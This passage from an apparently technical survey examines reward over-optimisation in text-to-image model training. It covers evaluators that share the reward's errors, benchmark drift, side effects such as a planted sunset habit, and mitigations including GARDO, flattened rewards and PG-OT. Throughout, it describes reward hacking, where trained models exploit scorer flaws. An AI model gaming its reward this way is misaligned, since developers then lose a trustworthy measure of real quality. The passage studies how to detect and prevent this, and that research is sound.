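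A held-out evaluator is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the reward. Suppose the reward is $q + s + e$, where $q$ is real quality, $s$ is a bonus for glossy pictures and $e$ is an error specific to this scorer. The held-out evaluator measures $q + s + f$, with the same gloss bonus but its own error $f$. If all four terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 1$ raises the averages of $q$, $s$ and $e$ by 1 each and leaves the average of $f$ unchanged. The reward goes up by 3, the held-out score by 2 and real quality by 1. The held-out score shows that the reward overstates the gain, but it still rises twice as much as real quality.

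The held-out score can also rise while real quality falls. If people dislike gloss so much that real quality is $q - 2s$, the same training lowers quality by 1 but still raises the held-out score by 2.

Such overlap is common. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, for example, were all trained on similar human comparisons. PickScore and the early versions of HPS are also fine-tuned copies of CLIP, which makes CLIPScore a poor check on either. Li and colleagues faced a related problem, because the model that guided their training and the main model used to evaluate the results both belonged to the Qwen3-VL family. They repeated the evaluation with InternVL, a vision-language model from another developer, and with GenEval's object detector. Their method improved the images' fit to the prompt on both measures. The detector is the more independent check, since vision-language models from different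 developers may have learned from much of the same web data.

### Evaluators that fall behind the models

A fixed evaluator can also become less accurate as image models change. GenEval relies on a fixed object detector, and newer models may produce pictures unlike those the detector was trained on. When they do, the detector marks correct images as wrong. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which detectors fail on artistic styles that were rare or missing in their training data.

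Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that GenEval agreed well with human judgment when it was released but has since moved far from it, a problem they call benchmark drift. In an audit by Mun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 judged 190 of the 227 images that GenEval had failed (84%) to be correct, which suggests the problem has become large.

GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, and an audit of failures alone can only raise the estimated accuracy, because it misses bad images that passed. Mun and colleagues tested EPIC's own checker with a better design, a sample of 1,000 decisions that included both passes and failures. Judged against GPT-5.6 Sol, the checker was right 91.7% of the time when it passed a requirement, but it recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that the images met.

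Marking correct pictures as failures does more harm when the evaluator is also the training reward. Suppose a model is asked for three dogs and draws three in each of four pictures, but the detector misses a dog in the one that looks like an oil painting. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO gives the painting an advantage of about −1.7 and the others about +0.6. The model would learn to avoid painterly pictures, and its counting score would rise even though it was already drawing the right number of dogs.

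GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, which has a vision-language model answer a separate question about each requirement and combines the probabilities of the right answers. Kamath and colleagues compared its scores with human judgments using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, an older question-based method. The differences are modest, and the stronger argument for Soft-TIFA is that it should remain reliable for longer, because models should still be able to answer simple questions about single details, whereas VQAScore's estimates tend to drift away from human judgments in the years after its underlying model is released.

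A low score can therefore mislead as much as a high one. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image model, reports that, of six recent models, GPT-Image-2 ranked first by human preference but only in the middle on GenEval. One configuration of Boogu-Image scored 0.92 on GenEval, but its developers released a version that scored 0.85, which they considered stronger. Some of this mismatch may not come from detector errors, because people also care about beauty, which GenEval doesn't measure.

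### Seeing what a gain cost

When several trustworthy scores are available, a Pareto front shows whether a gain on one came with a loss on another. Following earlier work by Astolfi and colleagues, Hall and colleagues measure consistency with the prompt by VQAScore, diversity by coverage and realism by precision, and plot each model or setting as a point. A point lies on the front if no other point is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one.

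Suppose that, before reward training, a model scores 0.70 for consistency and 0.60 for coverage with weak guidance, and 0.80 and 0.45 with strong guidance. After reward training, it scores 0.80 and 0.45 with weak guidance. Consistency has gone up by 0.10, but the developer could have got the same scores from the original model by turning up the guidance. If coverage had fallen only to 0.55, training would have achieved the same consistency as strong guidance with a smaller loss of coverage.

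A combined score can hide a trade-off between the qualities it measures. Hall and colleagues found that FID, which mixes realism and diversity, obscured which of the two a model was good at. They also found that how models ranked for consistency depended on the metric.

The training reward should not be one of the axes of a Pareto plot used to detect gaming. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' comparison of FLUX models trained on HPS, Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage but is still on the Pareto front for HPS and style coverage, because no other model had a higher HPS score. When GenEval replaces HPS, Flow-GRPO does worse than the untrained model on both axes.

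### Changes nobody asked for

An image can meet every requirement in the prompt and still have changed in ways the prompt doesn't mention. Three projects from 2026 measured such changes, but none tested a model before and after training on a numerical reward. Their results therefore show how to detect side effects but not how often rewards cause them.

In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) studied programs that edit chest X-rays to show more pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each editor made 20 successive changes to each of 240 real X-rays. A fixed classifier scored the effusion and 14 other findings, such as fractures or an enlarged heart, that should have stayed the same. A finding's off-target drift is how far its score moves, up or down, from its score on the original X-ray, averaged over the 20 edited versions. If the fracture score starts at 0.1, then is 0.3 for the first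 ten edits and 0.5 for the last ten, its drift is 0.3.

One editor used the classifier's gradient to increase effusion during sampling, and had a median drift of 0.46 across the 14 findings. Penalising changes in the other findings reduced the drift to 0.20, and effusion still increased almost as steadily. Two editors that did not use the classifier drifted more, at 0.62 and 0.75, so optimising the effusion score cannot be the only cause. Findings that often accompany effusion in real patients tended to drift most, which suggests first checking the attributes most correlated with the target.

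The same classifier measured the drift and supplied the penalty, which gave the penalised editor an advantage. Two radiology trainees found the penalised editor's progression easier to put in order than the unpenalised editor's, but the confidence intervals overlapped. A score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, yet Zhou reports 90th-percentile drifts of 1.30 and 1.55 for the two editors without guidance. The ranking of the editors is more believable than the exact values.

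Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, examined image models that developers had distilled for speed, training them to reproduce a slower model's results in a few steps. A prompt such as "a photo of a car" leaves the colour open, so each model has its own default mix of colours. The researchers generated 64 images for each of 192 prompts with the slow and fast models, and a vision-language model named the main colour. If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of colour $c$ in the two sets, the distance between them is

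$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|.$$

If a fast model draws 60% red cars and 20% grey cars where the slow model drew 40% of each colour, the distance is 0.2. Chance differences between samples also add to the distance. In a simulation with two identical distributions, samples of 64 images from each were about 0.2 apart on average, so Yin and colleagues subtract an estimate of the sampling noise.

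Across 14 pairs of models, the corrected colour shift ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Some fast models drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while the fast version of FLUX did the reverse. Changes in standard measures of quality, preference and diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects. When people labelled 1,000 images from six of the pairs, the shifts based on their labels ranked in nearly the same order.

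In the third test, the habit probe, Li and colleagues deliberately plant a side effect. An image model draws a picture, and a critic finds a mistake in it and rewrites the prompt. The image model then learns to produce from the original prompt what it would have produced from the rewritten one. Li and colleagues told the critic to put warm sunset light in every rewrite. After training, they used InternVL to check each new picture for it.

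They compared this method, which learns from the whole rewrite, with two others. One contrasts the rewrite with a version of the user's prompt edited to describe the faulty picture. The other, Hindsight Twins, contrasts two copies of the rewrite that differ only in the mistake, such as "three monkeys" instead of "four monkeys". Both copies mention the sunset, so it cancels out of the comparison.

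| Image model | Training method | GenEval 2 score | Sunset light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| | Whole rewrite | 19.4 | 82.1% |
| | Contrast with edited prompt | 16.0 | 99.6% |
| | Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein | None | 23.5 | 2.7% |
| | Whole rewrite | 22.8 | 85.0% |
| | Contrast with edited prompt | 26.7 | 89.9% |
| | Hindsight Twins | 25.4 | 2.1% |

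GenEval 2 does not penalise unrequested lighting. A developer who used this score to choose a version of FLUX.2-klein would pick the one that gives nine out of ten pictures sunset lighting.

These models learned from the critic's rewrites, not from a numerical reward. Li and colleagues also trained a model on a reward, using DiffusionNFT, but their results on habits do not include that model.

A planted habit is easy to find because the researchers know what to look for. With an ordinary critic, Hindsight Twins had the side effect of raising the share of Stable Diffusion's pictures with a plain background from 62% to 76%, and to 83% after further training. Li and colleagues describe this as preserving clean backgrounds, but the prompts didn't ask for plain backgrounds, and the change is larger than many of the colour shifts that Yin and colleagues measured.

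### Comparing the outputs with real data

Comparing a model with an earlier version shows what training changed, but we need real examples to tell whether the change was an improvement. For instance, to judge the plain backgrounds, we would need to know how common they are in real photographs of the same subjects.

The comparison should cover the typical value of an attribute as well as its spread. In the earlier sailor example, training on the log-odds moved the average amount of slang from 1 to 5 but left the standard deviation at 1, so a test of spread alone would miss the change. Only 1% of real sailors score above 3.3, compared with 95% of the trained model's outputs. A simple test for caricature is therefore to count the outputs that are more extreme than 99% of real examples. Where no real examples exist, CoMPosT can at least compare a persona's text with the model's other text.

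Scoring each group separately can reveal differences that are lost in an overall score. Using photographs taken by people around the world, Hall and colleagues found that newer image models had improved more in realism and diversity for some regions, such as Southeast Asia, than for others, such as Africa. A diversity score should pass the sanity checks relevant to the task before it is used in any of these comparisons.

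### Inspecting the highest-scoring outputs

Optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more common, and their scores are the most likely to be too high. If quality and the scorer's error vary equally and independently, then for an output that scores 4 points above average, on average 2 of those points come from better quality and 2 from error.

In one useful test, people rate a mix of the highest-scoring outputs and randomly chosen ones without seeing the scores. If they don't rate the highest-scoring outputs better, the score has stopped tracking quality in the range where training is pushing the model. Raters can also notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the misspelled numbers above the turtles in images from Black and colleagues' model. Automatic scorers are a poor substitute for people here, since most of those in Hong and colleagues' artifact test did little better than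 chance. It also helps to include some of the lowest-scoring outputs, because they can show that the evaluator hasn't kept up with changes in the model's outputs.

People can't see everything that raises a score. Nobody looking at Chu and colleagues' maps would have noticed the hidden pattern, which the researchers found only when they added noise. The same test works for other image scores. If noise or compression too slight for people to notice makes a score collapse, the score depends on something people can't see.

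## Preventing over-optimisation

A developer who finds that a model is exploiting its reward can return to an earlier checkpoint, but more training on the same reward will usually bring the problem back. Preventing this requires changing the reward, the way several rewards are combined, the sampling method, or how far training can move the model from its starting point.

### Limiting how far the model moves

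The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is early stopping, which ends training when held-out scores start to fall. In the language-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty had much the same effect, although this may have depended on the training settings. Both methods limit how far the model moves from its starting point, but neither improves its quality at a given distance.

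A single stopping point also has to work for every prompt. If pictures of dogs are best after 300 steps and pictures of shop signs after 900, stopping at 600 is too late for the dogs and too early for the signs.

When training combines several rewards, a penalty can reduce hacking and also raise the final score on one of them. *Flow-DPPO* trained image models on GenEval 2, CLIPScore and two preference predictors at once. A moderate penalty reduced early hacking of the secondary rewards and so kept them from dominating the updates. The final GenEval 2 score was higher than without the penalty, and no other reward ended lower.

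It is less clear how much variety a KL penalty protects. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But those probabilities can be very small. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, the optimum at $\beta = 0.01$ makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

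The penalty can also fail if the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose errors above $t$ occur in one of every $t^2$ outputs, so an error above a million occurs once in a trillion outputs. A model that produces such an output once in every thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 1,000, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02.

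If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, producing outputs with extreme errors more often barely raises the average reward. Errors above 6 occur in about one in a billion outputs, and increasing their frequency to one in a thousand raises the average reward by only 0.006. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of existing reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result is mainly a warning about future rewards.

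### Where the collapse comes from

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that reward hacking is inevitable without some form of regularisation. Their proof assumes that training maximises only the average reward, that the model can represent any distribution of images, and that a single image has the highest score for each prompt. The optimal model then generates that image every time, because any lower-scoring image would reduce the average. If several images tie for the highest score, generating any mix of them, or only one, is optimal.

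This holds for every reward, even a perfect one. It also explains why an earlier attempt to prevent collapse failed. Researchers had randomly switched off more than 95% of the scorer's parameters during training, but averaging the reward over these random choices gives another fixed reward, with its own best image.

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety. Under He and colleagues' definition, always drawing the best picture of a dog counts as reward hacking only if the true reward also values variety. The proof shows that unrestricted optimisation removes variety, but not that it makes individual images worse.

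Jena and colleagues also found that tuning the KL penalty takes a lot of compute. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a penalty strength of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each strength they tried required 32 GPU-hours of training. The penalty also applies equally to all denoising steps, although the early steps determine what kind of image appears and the late ones add detail.

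Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, uses both the original model and the reward-trained one during sampling. At each step $t$, it combines their predictions:

$$f(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{trained}}(x_t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, to 0 at the end. The original model therefore determines the composition, and the trained model completes the image. Users can adjust the weighting without retraining.

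On models trained for PickScore, this method balanced reward and variety better than either a KL penalty or shrinking the change in the model's parameters. The advantage was smaller for models trained for HPS. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred its images to the reward-trained model's for both variety and quality. The study did not include the other two methods.

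The approach relies on each composition having a high-reward version nearby. That is plausible for a change of style, but if the original model starts to draw three dogs instead of four, the trained model may take over too late to add the fourth. Consistent with this, fit to the prompt did not improve much.

Sinha and colleagues, who also blame the average reward for collapse, argue that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure. Their rescaling, called inverse probability scaling, changes the objective itself. It divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, $\hat{p}(o)$, with a floor of $\epsilon$:

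$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat{p}(o),\,\epsilon)}$$

Suppose 12 of 16 answers recommend Tokyo, one recommends Hanoi, and every valid city earns 1 point. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each Tokyo answer now earns 1.33 and the Hanoi answer earns 5. In idealised training without the floor $\epsilon$, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. A KL penalty then only controls how close the model stays to its original behaviour.

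Sinha and colleagues tested this on puzzles with many valid answers, using a KL penalty in every run. The scaling raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. In a search for drug-like molecules, it raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371.

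Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward can be undesirable when mediocre outcomes greatly outnumber excellent ones. If four excellent outcomes earn 1 point each and 1,000 mediocre ones earn 0.1 each, the model will produce an excellent outcome only 4% of the time. This problem did not arise in the puzzles because invalid answers earned nothing. The method also works only if some outcomes repeat within a group. If all 16 images in a group count as different, the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation cancels it. Group size mattered even on the causal puzzles, where the method found 18% of valid answers with groups of 4, 44% with groups of 16 and 26% with groups of 32.

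### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, keeps the KL penalty but applies it selectively. It works as follows:

1. **Compare the scorers.** The trained reward and two auxiliary scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, each rank the images in a batch. An image's uncertainty is the share of other images it beats on the trained reward, minus the average share it beats on the auxiliary scorers. If it beats 90% on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the others, its uncertainty is 0.65.
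2. **Penalise the outliers.** The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, initially the top 10%. This share grows when average uncertainty exceeds its recent range and shrinks when it falls below it.
3. **Update the reference model.** The current model replaces the reference model when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at the latest. The penalty therefore doesn't hold the model to its original abilities.
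4. **Favour unusual good images.** The algorithm multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing by being different. This acts as a quality gate.

GARDO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Training did not use PickScore, HPS-v3 or CLIPScore.

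| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPS-v3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty or division | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without step 4 | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

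GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage, though both preference scores ended slightly below the untrained model's. The ordinary KL penalty kept both preference scores higher but reached a GenEval score of only 0.81.

The comparison is clearer with DiffusionNFT as the training algorithm. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPS-v3 in 400 steps, while the ordinary penalty reached 0.90 and 10.04 in 1,200 steps. But diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6 even with GARDO.

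Loosening the penalty also helped the model learn to do things it could hardly do before. He et al. trained it to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with GRPO raised this to 9% with a strong penalty and 28% without one, while training with GARDO raised it to 38%.

Because GARDO updates its reference model, its penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. In the text-rendering task, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between steps 600 and 1,400, while HPS-v3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0. These losses are small, but they suggest that GARDO may delay over-optimisation rather than prevent it.

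### When the scorers share an error

GARDO can detect an inflated score only if the auxiliary scorers disagree with it. If they all overrate glossy pictures, there is no disagreement, and GARDO applies no penalty as training makes the pictures glossier. Averaging the scores doesn't help either, because it reduces only the errors that the scorers don't share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) formalises this argument and adds an exception. A shared error that gives every answer to a prompt the same bonus is harmless because it leaves their ranking unchanged, so training can exploit only shared errors that vary between answers.

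In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that using groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation in language models, especially when the members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. But some hacks survived because every member made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged answers to school maths problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

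The auxiliary scorers in GARDO have known weaknesses of this kind. In Hong and colleagues' artifact test, the aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, and ImageReward made many mistakes. He and colleagues count both scorers among their "unseen" measures, although the scorers helped decide which images to penalise. The final diversity score uses the same embedding model as the distances in step 4, so it is weaker evidence than the results on PickScore and HPS-v3.

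### Making the reward harder to exploit

A more reliable reward reduces the need to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was trained to avoid overestimating answers, the language model did better without the penalty, because the penalty excluded good policies as well as bad ones.

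For images, ArtifactReward and D²-Align correct particular faults in a scorer. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a more general defence that leaves the scorer unchanged. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on a classifier. If an image's score depends on tiny details, it should fall sharply when the details change slightly. They therefore replace the reward $r(x)$ with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

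$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

Suppose one image scores 0.9 but drops to 0.3 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.7 and drops to 0.65. The first image ranks higher under the original reward, but flattening the reward reverses the ranking. To avoid searching the whole neighbourhood, the approximation takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

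The full method also slightly changes the image model's parameters, again in the direction that lowers the reward, before it generates the image and calculates the update. This requires an extra gradient calculation at every training step. The method works with training that backpropagates through the scorer, and Kim and Sim have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO.

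During one training run on HPS, the images' PickScore and ImageReward scores fell as the reward became sharper (correlations with sharpness of −0.80 and −0.67, respectively). Sharpness and over-optimisation could both increase with training time, so this alone does not show that one causes the other.

Comparisons between training methods are better evidence. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS test prompts, with HPS as the training reward. AlignProp and ReFL are existing methods that backpropagate through a scorer.

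| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

AlignProp alone raised HPS but lowered PickScore. Flattening the reward reversed the drop in PickScore and raised HPS by another 7 points, so some of the benefit probably comes from more effective optimisation and not only from blocking exploits. ReFL alone did not lower PickScore, and it gained much less from flattening.

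Seventeen people compared images from the larger models Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened versions' appearance 57% to 65% of the time and their fit to the prompt 57% to 68% of the time. Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive. The comparisons also did not measure variety. Flattening should do little about a broad bias, since a glossy picture remains glossy after a tiny change.

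### Combining rewards without one target for every prompt

Training on several rewards usually means maximising a weighted sum of them, with the same target for every prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* presents PG-OT, a method that sets a separate target for each prompt because attainable scores vary between prompts.

Before training, the model generates many images for a prompt, and their scores determine that prompt's Pareto front. During training, the algorithm finds new images that fall short of the front and moves their scores towards it. It uses optimal transport to match each of these images to a point on the front, minimising the total squared distance between their scores.

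Suppose the front contains the scores (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) for prompt fit and beauty, and two new images score (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Matching each image to the point that is stronger on the same objective gives a total squared distance of 0.4, compared with 0.72 for the opposite matching. The first image therefore moves mainly towards better fit and the second mainly towards greater beauty. A weighted sum would push both in the same direction.

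The starting model has already produced every image on this front, so the model should be able to reach the target without exploiting the scorer much further. A target made only of these images also limits how much the model can improve. PG-OT therefore has a second stage that moves each image towards better ones from the current model.

In the first stage, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the system drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The second stage uses only scorers that predict human preferences well. On two sets of human comparisons, CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer scorers, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered the HP score by 4.4%.

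An average can hide images that got worse, so the PG-OT paper also reports the share of images that beat the baseline on every score. This share was 48% for two scores and 17.1% for four, which the paper describes as improvements of 11% and 3.4% over strong competing methods. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the shares would be 25% and 6.25%. People preferred PG-OT's images nearly 80% of the time. Even so, more than four fifths of the images failed to beat the baseline on at least one of the four scores. A Pareto front built from scorers that share a bias will also contain that bias.

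### Seeking variety in the starting noise

Developers can also increase variety without training on a diversity reward. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so changing the noise changes the image. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this in DetNO, a method that works on a batch of noise samples for one prompt.

The model first makes a one-step prediction of the image that each noise sample will produce. The prediction is rough but shows the layout and main colours. DetNO calculates a matrix $S$ of similarities between these predictions, then adjusts the noise to minimise

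$$-\log\det(S + \epsilon I) + \lambda \sum_i \|\hat{z}_i - \hat{z}_i^{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The first term is the determinant score for diversity, with a small $\epsilon$ for numerical stability. It pushes images apart most strongly when they are nearly identical. For two images with similarity $s$, ignoring $\epsilon$, the gradient with respect to $s$ has magnitude $2s/(1-s^2)$, which is 1.3 at a similarity of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.99. A sum of pairwise similarities would have the same gradient at both values.

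The second term, the constraint, keeps each prediction $\hat{z}_i$ near $\hat{z}_i^{\text{ref}}$, the prediction from the original noise. Without it, the easiest way to increase the determinant would be to move the noise far outside the range the model was trained on, where images may differ only because they are broken. The constraint's protection depends on the original predictions being good, because it does not check for prompt faithfulness or artifacts.

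In a toy problem with 16 clusters of points, 8 common and 8 rare, strong guidance lost the rare clusters. An earlier method based on pairwise distances recovered them but kept only four of the common ones. DetNO covered all 16. Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, DetNO also had the best Vendi score and average similarity within a batch. The Vendi score is closely related to the determinant, so the usefulness of the extra variety is a more independent test. When Lee and colleagues used DetNO's images to train classifiers that had few real examples, accuracy was significantly higher than with ordinary sampling or the pairwise method.

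Unlike MultiMaxPO, DetNO needs no list of categories, but it has to optimise the noise again for every batch. Lee and colleagues tested it on pretrained models whose images had become too similar under strong guidance. After reward training, a model may turn almost any noise into the same kind of picture, in which case optimising the noise would add much less diversity.

### Failures, methods and costs

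| Failure | Method tested | Main cost | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scores fall as the reward rises | KL penalty | Slower learning, and tuning for each model | It restricts good changes as well as bad ones |
| | GARDO | Two extra scorers and an embedding model | Errors that the scorers share, and slow drift |
| | Flattened reward | An extra gradient calculation per step | Broad biases, such as a preference for gloss |
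| Images for one prompt become alike after reward training | Annealed Importance Guidance | Running two models during sampling | Little improvement in fit to the prompt |
| Training settles on a few of many valid answers | Inverse probability scaling | A way to recognise repeated outcomes | Free text and images, where outcomes rarely repeat |
| One reward improves at the expense of others | PG-OT | Many scored images per prompt, and a monitoring model | Most images did not improve on all four scores |
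| Images become alike under strong guidance | DetNO | Optimising the noise for each batch | Collapse caused by reward training |
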